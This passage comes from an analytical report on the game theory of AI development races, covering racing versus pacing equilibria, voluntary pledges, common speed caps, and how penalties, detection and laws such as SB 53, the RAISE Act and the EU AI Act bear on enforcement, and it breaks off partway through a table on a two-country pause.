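When the hazard is between 0.05 and 0.15, pacing and racing are both equilibria. With a hazard of 0.10 and a discount rate of 0.2, pacing is worth a third more to each firm than racing, yet a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. The width of this range is (1 − g)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. A cap that held both firms to the threshold's pace would be slack above this range and would bind below it. Within the range, it would bind only if the firms had settled into a race.

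Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that pace give up less growth. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and at a hazard of 0.10 pacing would be the only one of the two strategies in equilibrium. This is a reason to fund safety research even if no one limits speed. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a race is still possible when the rise is gentle enough, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. In that version, pacing is also easier to sustain when firms are patient, because they give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

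A late start can rule out restraint. With a hazard of 0.10 and a discount rate of 0.2, two tied firms that are already above the threshold will stop only if the threshold can catch up with them within about 2.3 years. If the wait is longer, they lose too much growth and face too much danger in the meantime, so they never stop.

Self-sustaining cooperation can also be unsafe. Firms that can respond to the whole history of the race, and not just to its current state, can sometimes earn more than they would by pacing. With these numbers and a hazard between 0.05 and 0.10, Fudenberg and Koh's result implies an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing beyond the threshold, and both earn more than they would by staying on it. Because the firms cooperate for profit, an agreement they enforce among themselves may allow risks that an outside authority would not.

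### When progress is hidden

So far, each firm has been able to see its rival's capability at every moment. But AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model and deploying it. Only deployed models earn profits and create danger, and rivals can see a firm's progress only from the models it has deployed.

A firm can now race in secret for the length of the lag. When its rival notices and starts racing too, the cheat already has a lead, which it keeps. The threat of a race still deters cheating, but less and less as the lag grows. In the numerical example, again with a discount rate of 0.2, their condition gives these limits:

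| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.06 | 0.7 years |
| 0.10 | 4.1 years |
| 0.14 | 13.1 years |
| 0.15 or more | Pacing survives any lag |

At a hazard of 0.10, a firm that cheats for 4.1 years earns about 50 percent more profit than if its rival had kept level, which is just enough to make up for the danger and the race that follows. At 0.06, pacing is worth only slightly more than racing, so a much smaller lead is enough to make cheating worthwhile. At 0.15 and above, racing is so dangerous that a firm prefers to pace even if its rival would never catch it cheating.

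With a lag, a joint race also remains possible, however high the hazard. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot make anyone safer by slowing down, because the rival still pushes the frontier forward. Fudenberg and Koh use an ordinary Nash equilibrium here, which does not test whether a firm would still want to race if it found itself ahead.

A firm could shorten the lag by revealing its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest doing this by having the company host an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Firms that can change pace can use knowledge of each other's progress to respond to a breach, which makes a breach less attractive. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous, but in their 2013 model each team sets its safety level only once, and a leader that knows the size of its lead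 knows how much safety it can cut.

Other assumptions in the model also make voluntary restraint easier to sustain. Both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, and it advances at the same rate whether they race or pause. Two real companies might disagree about what is safe, and then one company's honest pacing would look like cheating to the other. With more than two firms, each would also have more rivals to watch.

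### Releasing a product too early or too late

Two equilibria can also arise when firms choose a product's release date. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms can each deploy an AI system now, or test it first and deploy it later if it passes. Early deployment reveals whether a system is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm withdraws the system and pays for part of the harm. If both systems are safe, a firm that deployed before its rival keeps more than half the market.

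Suppose two firms' systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 55 percent chance that they are unsafe, and that tests always detect the problem. The whole market is worth 1 per period, and the liability for an unsafe system is also 1. Deploying early then loses 0.10 on average in the first period, and the firms would jointly do best to test. Both wait if the first mover would keep 60 percent of the market, but both deploy early if it would keep 80 percent.

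At 70 percent, each firm does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. If the rival waits, a firm gets 0.225 by waiting and 0.215 by deploying. If the rival deploys, the firm gets 0.135 by waiting and 0.175 by deploying. In the bad equilibrium, both firms deploy and end up worse off than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

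This result depends on how the model divides liability. When both firms deploy, each has half the market and pays half the liability, so a rival's entry halves the expected loss from going early. If each firm paid in full for its own system's failure, early deployment by both would give each −0.10, and the bad equilibrium would disappear. The result also depends on the systems being so similar that either both are safe or neither is. If their risks were independent, both firms would wait even at a 70 percent share, because the rival might fail its test and never enter, which would make a protected share of the market worth less.

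Firms can also wait too long. Suppose that the chance of an unsafe system is 60 percent, that tests miss a quarter of unsafe systems, and that the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. If only one firm moved first, it would earn 0.04, and its rival, which could watch the result before deciding, would earn 0.16. If both waited, each would earn about 0.07. Neither wants to go first, although the two would earn 0.20 in total if one did, compared with 0.14 if neither did.

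Without a cap, developers in this case hold back more than is best for them as a group. A speed cap cannot correct this, and it may not need correcting, because Choi and colleagues find that when a failure would do great harm to society, welfare is usually highest if neither firm deploys early. For races to the bottom, they suggest reducing first-mover advantages and the similarity between systems. Choi and colleagues also see a case for direct regulation, since governments may have few ways to do either.

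### Restraint that forestalls a law

Companies may hold back voluntarily because they expect a law if they don't. Economists have studied this mostly in pollution control. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) shows that a regulator and a single polluter can always find an agreement that benefits both. If a firm sees a 50 percent chance of a law that would cost it $10 million, it gains from any agreement that removes the threat for less than $5 million. The more likely the law is, the more pollution the firm will agree to cut. Agreement is harder to reach with several firms, because each would prefer that the others make the cuts.

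Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate the problem with two firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 and will tax both firms if they miss the target. Under the tax, each would emit 8 units and keep $64. If they shared the cuts voluntarily, each would earn $96. But if one firm makes the whole cut, it earns $84 and the other earns $100. Sharing is therefore not an equilibrium. In equilibrium, one firm makes the whole cut, because the $84 it earns is still more than the $64 it would keep under the tax.

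The threat of the tax gets the firms to meet the target. It would be more fragile in a research race, because a developer that held back for the whole industry would also fall behind its rivals. Even in the pollution example, the threat can fail if the target is very demanding. If the regulator wants total emissions of 12, a firm that makes the whole cut earns $36, the same as it would keep under the tax, so doing nothing is also an equilibrium.

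Developers must also want to avoid the threatened law. Dawson and Segerson assume that firms gain nothing directly from lower emissions, so regulation only makes them worse off. But developers who share the harm from a race can benefit from regulation. In the worked example, both developers would rather have a common cap of 0.5, or even a complete stop, than race, so threatening them with either rule would give them no reason to slow down first. A threat could still work if the law brought other burdens, such as heavy paperwork or a tax, or if developers thought the danger was small.

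The threat must also be credible. Segerson (2018) notes in a review of this research, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, that some scholars consider voluntary approaches most effective when backed by a strong threat. A threat is hard to keep strong if the companies facing it can influence it. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, Glachant (2003) therefore seeks to explain both the threatened limit and its chance of becoming law, which simpler models take as given.

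### Pledges that are optional to sign

Another arrangement leaves developers free to refuse a commitment but punishes those who make one and break it. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, examine it in a model where pairs of developers race for a large prize. A developer can take safety precautions, which take time and money, or skip them and work faster. A developer that skips them risks a disaster that would wipe out its own winnings.

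Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and that the prize is much larger than anything earned along the way. The developers are jointly better off taking precautions if the risk of disaster exceeds 33 percent. But when developers copy whichever behavior pays best, precautions prevail without outside help only if the risk exceeds 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between 33 and 78 percent the dilemma zone.

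The upper part of this zone is a trust dilemma, where a safe equilibrium may exist without developers ever reaching it. The model's payoffs imply that once the risk exceeds about 67 percent, a developer with a careful rival does best to be careful too. But until the risk reaches 78 percent, imitation still tends to lead to a race, because a careful developer loses to a careless rival that avoids disaster, and earns almost nothing even if that rival fails.

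Punishing everyone who skips precautions can reduce the danger in the dilemma zone. It also deters risk-taking below 33 percent, where the developers would jointly gain from it, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. In their alternative, before two developers start, they can pledge to take precautions, and the pledge takes effect only if both sign. If a signatory then cheats, either the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that refuses to sign faces no penalty, but a developer that was willing to sign also skips precautions when competing with it, so refusing gives no speed advantage.

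In the simulations, developers that openly refused to sign and took risks became the most common type when the risk was low. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, developers that signed, complied and punished cheats dominated. Pledges thus made developers more cautious where they needed to be, without suppressing risk-taking where it benefited them jointly.

The arrangement works best if punishment slows the cheat much more than the punisher. When it slowed both equally, some developers signed and then cheated. If an institution does the punishing, the honest developer isn't slowed, but the penalties must still be large enough. When Han and colleagues halved the penalties, over-regulation fell, but so did safety in the dilemma zone. Someone must also detect the cheating. The model assumes this will happen, but in practice detection costs money.

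The case for leaving developers free to refuse also depends on who suffers from a disaster. The model counts only the developers' payoffs, so at a 30 percent risk of disaster, skipping precautions counts as the better outcome. This is reasonable if the disaster is a failed product. If the disaster would hit everyone, a developer that refuses to sign endangers rivals and the public, who never agreed to the risk. A developer that was willing to sign but races in response adds to the danger.

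## What changes when a cap binds every developer

Developers cannot opt out of a common cap that an authority fully enforces, as they can with a pledge. In the worked example, each developer under such a cap shows the restraint it would choose freely or the restraint the authority enforces, whichever is larger.

### The larger of two levels

Suppose the authority caps both speeds at some c below 0.75, the speed at which developers settle without a cap. A developer's best response to a rival at speed x_j is 1 − x_j/3. Since the rival cannot exceed c, this best response is at least 1 − c/3, which is above 0.75 and so above the cap. The developer's payoff rises with its own speed up to the best response, so it does best by running at c. The same is true of its rival, so both run at the cap.

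Now suppose c is 0.75 or higher. Both developers can still run at 0.75, and neither gains by changing, because the cap has only taken away speeds that neither wanted. It creates no new equilibrium either. With a cap of 0.9, for example, a developer at the cap would face a rival at 0.7. Its own best response to 0.7 is 0.77, so it would slow down. In every case, then, the restraint of each developer is

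r = max(0.25, enforcement level)

| Cap | Enforcement level | Speed of each | Payoff of each | Gain from secretly exceeding the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |

Tightening the cap from 0.9 to 0.76 doesn't change either developer's speed. Below 0.75, each reduction in the cap lowers both speeds by the same amount. Full compliance is therefore weak evidence that a cap works, because developers can comply with a cap of 0.9 without slowing down. It is better evidence if they run right at the cap.

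Under a binding cap, a developer also does not need to predict its rival's speed, because the cap is the developer's best permitted speed whatever legal speed the rival chooses.

### Why developers might welcome a cap

Every cap below 0.75 leaves both developers better off than racing. Each would pay up to 0.52 for a cap of one third.

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, found the same preference among professional ice hockey players. Many played without helmets, partly because they thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player told *Newsweek* that this was foolish, and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Schelling adds that compulsion can change how other people judge a choice. A hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting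 helmet his league requires. The same may be true of AI companies. If one lab slowed down alone, investors might think it was in technical trouble, but they would have less reason to think so if the law slowed every lab. The worked example does not include this benefit.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) proves a related result for business partners. One company builds a general-purpose model, a specialist adapts it for a particular use, and the two share revenue that grows with the safety of the finished product. In the simplest example, with an equal split, the first company brings safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each gets a payoff of 0.19. If a regulator requires 0.5 from the first company and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and both payoffs rise to 0.25. Without the rule, each partner does too little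 because it pays the full cost of its own effort but keeps only half the revenue. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some firms openly call for regulation.

A cap can also be too tight for the developers' own good. Below one third, each further cut reduces their benefit by more than it reduces cost and harm. A cap of 0.2 is worth as much to them as one of 0.47, and a complete stop is worth as much as a cap of two thirds. Schelling gives the example of a congestion scheme that keeps each car off the road two days a week, when one day would have brought most of the relief.

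In the worked example, even the strictest cap beats racing, but only because the danger is large. If the shared harm were a quarter as large at every speed, free developers would race at full speed and get 0.5 each. The best cap would be two thirds. A cap of one third, ideal in the original example, would leave developers no better off than racing, and anything stricter would leave them worse off. An authority that wants to help developers therefore needs some idea of how dangerous the work is, which developers and their critics disagree about.

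### What a binding cap removes and what it leaves

A developer that slows to 0.5 alone faces a rival at 0.83 and receives a payoff of −0.47. At the same speed under a common cap, it receives 0.25. Compared with racing, slowing to 0.5 therefore lowers its payoff by 0.28 when it acts alone but raises it by 0.44 under the cap. The cap prevents the developer from losing position and stops the rival from adding danger by speeding up.

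This protection does not cover a developer that slows below the cap. With both developers at 0.5, one that slows to 0.4 loses 0.10 by falling behind and another 0.015 on the other terms. Without a cap, a developer that slows by 0.1 from 0.75 loses about the same amount, 0.10, once its rival has responded. The cap therefore does not reduce the loss from extra caution. A developer that considers the limit too lax still has the same reason not to go beyond it alone, and would do better to argue for a stricter limit.

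Developers also still have an incentive to cheat under the cap, and it grows quickly as the cap tightens. A developer gains 0.06 by secretly exceeding a cap of 0.6, but 0.46 by exceeding a cap of one third, which is more than the 0.33 it earns by complying. The cap that is best for the developers is therefore much harder to maintain than a looser one.

When the work becomes safer, free developers use part of the improvement to go faster, which a binding cap prevents. Suppose safety research halves the shared harm at every speed. Free developers would speed up from 0.75 to 1, so the expected harm to each would fall only from 1.13 to 1.00. Under a cap of 0.5, their speed would not change, and the harm would fall by half, from 0.50 to 0.25.

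Gan finds the same rebound in his model of three AI labs. When every lab must raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety research from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving none to serve customers. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall to 4 percent if a common rule on capability research accompanied the same safety share. In both models, a safety requirement achieves more when combined with a speed limit, although the two are sometimes presented as alternatives.

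### What the rule depends on

The rule assumes that both developers are equally strong, comply fully, and choose their speeds at the same time. It also assumes that the cap covers every rival and every kind of work that could put a developer ahead.

A developer that could commit to a speed first would choose full speed. A cap of 0.9 would slow it from 1 to 0.9, but its rival would speed up from 0.67 to 0.7, so total speed would fall only from 1.67 to 1.60. The same cap changes nothing when the developers choose simultaneously.

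Laufer and colleagues show that a weak rule can also do harm when one party moves first. Like the racing developers, the specialist in their setup delivers the larger of the legal minimum and the safety it would have chosen. But the company that builds the underlying model chooses before the specialist does. Suppose the two partners already reach a safety level of 0.5, and the regulator requires 0.4 from the specialist alone. The first company can now invest nothing, because the law makes the specialist supply the required safety. Safety falls to 0.4, the first company gains, and the specialist loses most of its profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every division of revenue in which both partners get a share, some weak requirement backfires in this way.

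That result does not apply directly to a speed limit on rivals, because a developer in a race cannot have a rival exercise restraint on its behalf. It is still a reason for caution about rules that apply only to the last company in a chain, because a requirement below current practice can change behavior if it guarantees what someone else will do.

### When developers could race or hold back

The rule also assumes a single voluntary equilibrium, but a trust dilemma has two. In the version of the worked example where both developers lose an extra 0.3 if either exceeds 0.5, a cap of 0.5 raises each developer's payoff from −0.49 to 0.25 if they were racing, but changes nothing if they were already holding back. An observer who sees both developers running at the cap cannot tell which case applies without knowing what they would have expected of each other had there been no cap.

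A cap is also easier to enforce here than in a prisoner's dilemma. Once both developers are at 0.5, neither wants to go faster, because the extra loss outweighs the gain from cheating. Schelling similarly distinguishes choices that people will stick to once everyone expects them from choices that require lasting enforcement.

Even a cap that is too loose to end the race can help. With a limit of 0.6, both developers might still run at 0.6 and suffer the extra loss. But a developer that holds back at 0.5 can fall at most 0.1 behind. It should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 26 percent likely to do so too, compared with about 40 percent without the cap.

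### Would restraint outlast the cap?

If a cap only has to move developers from one equilibrium to another, the authority might be able to lift it later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that can race ahead of a rising safety threshold, this depends on the hazard. If the hazard is too low to sustain pacing, two firms level at the threshold would resume racing as soon as the cap ended. If pacing and racing are both equilibria, what the firms did after the cap ended would depend on their expectations.

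In that model, a temporary cap can help firms that have gone too far to stop on their own. In the earlier numerical example, two equally advanced firms above the threshold would pause only if safety research could catch up within about 2.3 years. If it needed five years, a compulsory pause of 2.7 years would reduce the remaining time to 2.3 years, and from then on waiting would be an equilibrium without any rule. Until then, both firms would earn more by racing, so they would have reason to oppose a cap that they might later keep to voluntarily.

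Lifting inspections along with the cap could undo the gain, because pacing can break down when firms see each other's progress too late. Two firms might manage without a cap but still need inspections.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether coordination persists after incentives end. Most use a game in which effort is costly and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so groups can settle on high or low effort. Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007), in *Solving coordination failure with “all-or-none” group-level incentives*, let groups settle on low effort and then introduced temporary rewards or penalties. Coordination improved while the incentives lasted, but effort tended to fall again afterwards.

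Romero (2011) found that history can matter a great deal. At the same cost of effort, groups chose high effort 85 percent of the time if the cost had risen to that level, and 13 percent if it had fallen to it. Groups that had learned to cooperate at a low cost mostly continued when the cost rose. Cooper and Brandts (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, raised the benefits of coordination for groups that had failed to coordinate. This helped, and small increases worked as well as large ones, perhaps because the change mattered mainly as a signal to try again.

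The relapse that Hamman and colleagues observed may have happened because compliance with an incentive reveals little about what others would do without it. The same problem arises under a binding cap, where a developer runs at the cap whatever it expects of its rival, so years of compliance need not build trust. Loosening the cap in small steps would let developers see whether their rivals stay below the new limit. Romero's results fit this idea, but they come from laboratory groups, and nobody has tried it with AI companies.

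A common cap might still help after it ends. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponents' earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Developers would leave a common cap roughly level and with a record of mutual restraint, although that restraint would have been compulsory.

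### A common limit on three AI labs

Gan's model gives a sense of how much a common cap might achieve in an AI race. Without a cap, his three labs each choose a research share of 50 percent. At any lower share common to all three, each lab would gain by speeding up, so a cap below 50 percent becomes the share that every lab uses, as in the worked example. His formulas and results imply the following outcomes.

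| Limit on capability research (percent of computing power) | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 18 | 75 |
| 25 | 22 | 66 |
| 10 | 28 | 52 |
| 7.7 | 30 | 47 |
| 5 | 33 | 40 |
| 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

The limit of 0.06 percent maximizes the labs' joint payoff. It allows more capability research over time, because the labs' computing power doubles every six months in the model. By month 69 they own about 2,900 times what they started with, and 0.06 percent of that is more than their entire initial stock. For the first few years, though, this rule would be close to a ban on capability research.

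If the rule must not delay the end of the takeoff period by more than a year, the best limit is 7.7 percent. The period then lasts 30 months and the risk is 47 percent. The first year of delay cuts the risk by 28 percentage points, and the next 39 months cut it by another 41.

These reductions depend on Gan's assumption that safety research stays productive while capability research is very slow. They are also smaller when the risk at full speed is lower. If that risk is 25 percent, the best common limit is 0.72 percent of computing power, which lowers the risk to 3.8 percent.

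### Sharing every finding instead of limiting speed

Gan finds that labs would slow to the same pace without any limit if each published all its capability findings immediately. They would all work from one shared frontier, so no lab could get ahead, and speed would no longer improve anyone's chance of winning the commercial prize. The hazard externality would also disappear. One lab's extra research would bring the common finish forward by a third as much as extra research by all three, and would add a third as much hazard. Each lab would therefore weigh the benefit of speed against the harm in the same proportion as the whole industry.

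In practice, labs would publish late, keep some findings to themselves, and inform foreign rivals as well. Gan notes that each of these moves the outcome away from the ideal. An authority would also have to police openness instead of speed, because a lab that secretly withholds its best results regains a private reason to race.

Gan also assumes that research costs nothing to the lab that does it. The worked example shows why this matters. Suppose both developers share everything, so each progresses at the average of their two speeds, but each still pays for its own work. Each then chooses a speed of 0.25, below the joint optimum of one third, because its rival gets half the benefit of its spending. Each receives a payoff of 0.31, slightly less than the 0.33 under the best cap. Full openness leaves a mild free-rider problem, but the developers do much better than in a race.

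### A minimum standard for release

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) studies a limit on release dates instead of research speed. Two firms each develop a system that becomes better and safer with time, and the first to release takes more than half the market. Neither can safely wait, because its rival would gain by releasing a moment earlier.

In Qi's numerical example, the first mover gets 70 percent of the market and quality runs from 0 to 1. Without regulation, the two firms release at time 0.38 (in arbitrary units), when quality has reached 0.32. A firm without a rival would wait until 2.40. The best date for society, once harm from unsafe systems is counted, is 2.64, when quality is 0.93. If a regulator forbids release below that quality, both firms release as soon as they reach it.

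A weaker standard also helps, as long as it exceeds the quality at which firms would release without a rule. By Qi's formula, requiring a quality of 0.8 would achieve about 93 percent of the possible gain in welfare. A standard above 0.93 delays useful products for too little extra safety. With these numbers, though, racing does so much harm that even a permanent ban would be better than no rule, as in the worked example.

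Qi compares the standard with a tax on each release equal to the harm it does. The tax delays release only to 0.78 and closes 54 percent of the welfare gap, because it does not address the advantage of going first. Similarly, in the worked example, a developer that had to pay for the harm it causes its rival would still run at 0.5 to be ahead, while a cap of one third addresses both the harm and the incentive to be ahead.

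However, the regulator must be able to measure quality. Qi's closest real example is the EU's AI Act, whose detailed technical standards have been delayed several times. A standard that nobody can define precisely may amount to a waiting period, which in Qi's model can make the released systems less safe.

### Whose best cap?

Suppose that, in the worked example, a disaster would harm the public as much as it harms the two developers together. The best cap for everyone combined would then be 0.2, rather than the one third that is best for the developers alone. The developers would give up only 0.05 each, but they would be much more tempted to cheat.

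If the public would lose nothing in a disaster and would gain as much from the technology as the developers do, the best cap would be two thirds. If the public shared in both the gains and the losses, the best cap would be 0.4. So developers who lobby for a cap of one third might be asking for too much restraint or too little.

In Qi's example, the two interests nearly coincide. If the firms could credibly commit to 2.40, the date a single firm would choose, welfare would be almost as high as at 2.64. But a single firm would choose its date without considering harm to society, so the gap would widen if unsafe systems did more damage.

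Schelling warns that a group's difficulty in disciplining itself is a problem for the group but not necessarily for everyone else, since its members may be conspiring to organize a monopoly. Firms that agree to slow research could use the same meetings to agree on prices. Gan thinks competition authorities can treat a limit on the pace of research differently from an agreement on prices or output, though he adds that his model does not prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Developers who ask for a cap probably expect to gain from one, but their request is weak evidence that the level they propose is right.

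## How penalties and detection decide whether a cap binds

The caps in the previous section held because developers obeyed them. A real authority has to detect and penalize developers who exceed the limit. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes 1998), a survey of environmental enforcement, notes that this costs money, so enforcement is usually incomplete. Incomplete enforcement can still slow a race, though by less than full compliance would.

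### A penalty that grows with the breach

In the worked example with a legal cap of one third, the joint optimum, a developer above the cap expects to pay φ for each unit of speed beyond it. φ is the fine per unit multiplied by the chance that the authority detects and punishes the breach. A φ of 1 could mean a fine of 1 per unit that is always imposed, or a fine of 4 per unit that is imposed one time in four.

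The penalty reduces the gain from speeding up from 3 to 3 − φ, so a developer above the cap stops where 3 − φ = 3x_i + x_j. Two identical developers therefore settle at

x = (3 − φ)/4

but never below the cap, because slower developers owe nothing. With φ = 1, both run at 0.5. They comply fully only when φ reaches 5/3. The law demands a restraint of 0.67 in either case, but with φ = 1 its enforcement level is 0.5.

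When the penalty is too weak to bring full compliance, the level of the cap doesn't affect speed. With φ = 1, developers run at 0.5 whether the cap is one third or zero. The stricter cap only triples each developer's expected penalty, from 0.17 to 0.5, which leaves them worse off than racing with no law. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, found the same result for polluting firms. If the fine is proportional to the excess, a firm cuts pollution until the next cut would cost as much as the fine it saves. The cap therefore works as a price on speed, like the caps in contest theory that rivals may exceed at a cost.

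### A fixed fine

If the fine is the same for every breach, a developer that breaks the cap has no reason to break it only slightly. When its rival's speed is one third, the developer's best illegal speed is 0.89, which gains it 0.46. To deter this, the detection probability multiplied by the fine must reach 0.46.

If the authority catches one cheat in four, the fine has to be 1.85 to deter cheating, which is more than the 1.54 a company gains by cheating from its own benefit and its lead, after its own costs. If a company cannot pay more than it has earned, the authority must catch at least 30 percent of cheats, however large the official fine is.

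A fine that is slightly too small can bring back the full competitive disadvantage of restraint. Suppose the expected fine is 0.4. A developer gains by breaking the cap if its rival complies. Once that developer runs at 0.89, its rival would gain only 0.21 before the fine by breaking the cap too, so the rival complies. The developer that breaks the cap ends up with 0.40 after its expected fine, and its rival ends up with −0.75, the same as if it held back alone with no law. If the expected fine falls below 0.2, both race.

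A tighter cap needs stronger enforcement of either kind:

| Cap | Expected penalty per unit of excess | Expected fixed fine | Fixed fine if the authority catches one cheat in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1/3 | 1.67 | 0.46 | 1.85 |
| 0.2 | 2.20 | 0.81 | 3.23 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 6.00 |

At low speeds, an extra step costs little and adds little danger but brings the same benefit and lead as at higher speeds, so the net gain from it is larger. A tighter cap therefore needs a larger penalty per unit to offset that gain. A fixed fine has to offset the combined gain from every step between the cap and the cheat's preferred speed, so it rises even faster as the cap tightens. Tightening the cap from 1/2 to 1/3 raises the necessary penalty per unit by two thirds but nearly triples the necessary fixed fine.

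Whether an authority with weak powers should set a milder cap depends on the shape of the penalty, as Jones (1989) showed in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*. Two economists, W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser, had argued that it usually should. In the worked example, the milder cap works better with a fixed fine. An authority that can manage an expected fine of only 0.17 can hold developers to a cap of 0.5, but if it sets the cap at one third, they ignore it and race at 0.75. If it can instead charge 1 per unit of excess, they run at 0.5 under either cap, so the stricter cap does not speed them up.

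Real behavior may not have such sharp thresholds. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, note that people often comply even though inspections are rare. They tested one explanation for this in the laboratory and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted.

### Fines and detection in AI law

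The two main American state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, penalize large developers that fail to publish required documents, report incidents or follow their own safety frameworks, but do not limit how fast they develop AI. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) lists California's penalty as at most $1 million per violation, and New York's as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws define a large developer as one with over $500 million in annual revenue, so $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. If a state punished one violation in four, a $3 million fine would deter only violations worth less than $750,000 to the company. Fines of this size may be enough to make a company file a report, but they would be far too small to enforce a limit on development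 speed.

A proposal introduced in October 2026 comes closer to a cap. It would let a state office limit the computing resources that developers use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Fines would accrue daily, and PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* puts the maximum for a repeat violation at $90 million over 30 days. If one violation in four were punished, the expected fine would be $22.5 million, and a lab that valued the extra month of research at more than that would still gain by breaking the limit. The fine grows with the length of the breach but not with the amount of extra computing, so it gives a lab that has decided to break the limit no reason to keep the excess small. The attorney general could also ask a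 court to halt dangerous activities, which may deter labs more than a fine because it would take away the gain from breaking the limit.

Fines under the EU's AI Act scale with company size and can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Detection may be the weaker part of the deterrent. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) quotes an estimate from SaferAI, an advocacy group, that only about 35 people at the EU's AI Office work on enforcement.

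How much penalties and detection matter depends on what compliance costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from Indian data-protection law in which complying costs 100 million rupees a year and a punished breach costs 3.5 billion in fines and lost reputation. A 3 percent chance of detection is then enough to make complying worthwhile, and the paper concludes that whether companies comply depends more on the regulator's capacity to detect breaches than on the size of the fine. A speed limit on research is harder to enforce because obeying it can mean giving up a lead.

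Outsiders can detect some violations. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputes the claim. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes the case as a possible first test of the law. A watchdog can compare a company's published promises with its released products, but it would be unlikely to find a secret training run that way. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty.

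Two California laws of September 2026 create a voluntary state credential for AI auditors and require them to register, but don't require developers to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A later executive order raises the possibility of placing credentialed auditors inside frontier companies. Those auditors would probably do more to detect violations of a limit on research speed than any number of people reading published reports.

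Making up for poor detection with very large fines hurts honest developers, because authorities sometimes fine them by mistake. Suppose that in the worked example the authority catches one cheat in four but also wrongly fines one honest developer in twenty. Cheating then raises the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points, so the fine must be 2.31 to deter it. At that level, an honest developer expects to lose 0.12, about a third of what it earns under the cap. If the authority caught half of all cheats with the same error rate, a fine of 1.03 would be enough to deter cheating, and an honest developer would expect to lose only 0.05.

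*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) analyzes the trade-off between detection and punishment for organizations that audit people who try to game their decisions. An organization that pays for detection but does not bear the harm from false accusations will choose the harshest punishment available and as little detection as possible. When that harm is taken into account and grows with the square of the punishment's severity, the best response to a stronger temptation to cheat is to catch more cheats without punishing each one more harshly. By that reasoning, an authority that tightens a speed cap should spend more on inspectors before it raises penalties.

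### Paying for a pause between two countries

Countries may have no authority above them that can impose a fine. In that case, the penalty for cheating is the other side's response when it finds out. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion to his model of three labs, Gan (2026) works out when the threat of that response can sustain a pause. He models a leading country and a follower six months behind that agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. They pay for monitoring at the start, and then each chooses whether to comply or advance in secret.

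Gan assigns a value of 1 to survival and another 4 to strategic control over AI. The countries share the 4 equally unless one of them breaks away successfully. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country's payoffs, before any deduction for monitoring, are as follows.

| Outcome for a country | Risk of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
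| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
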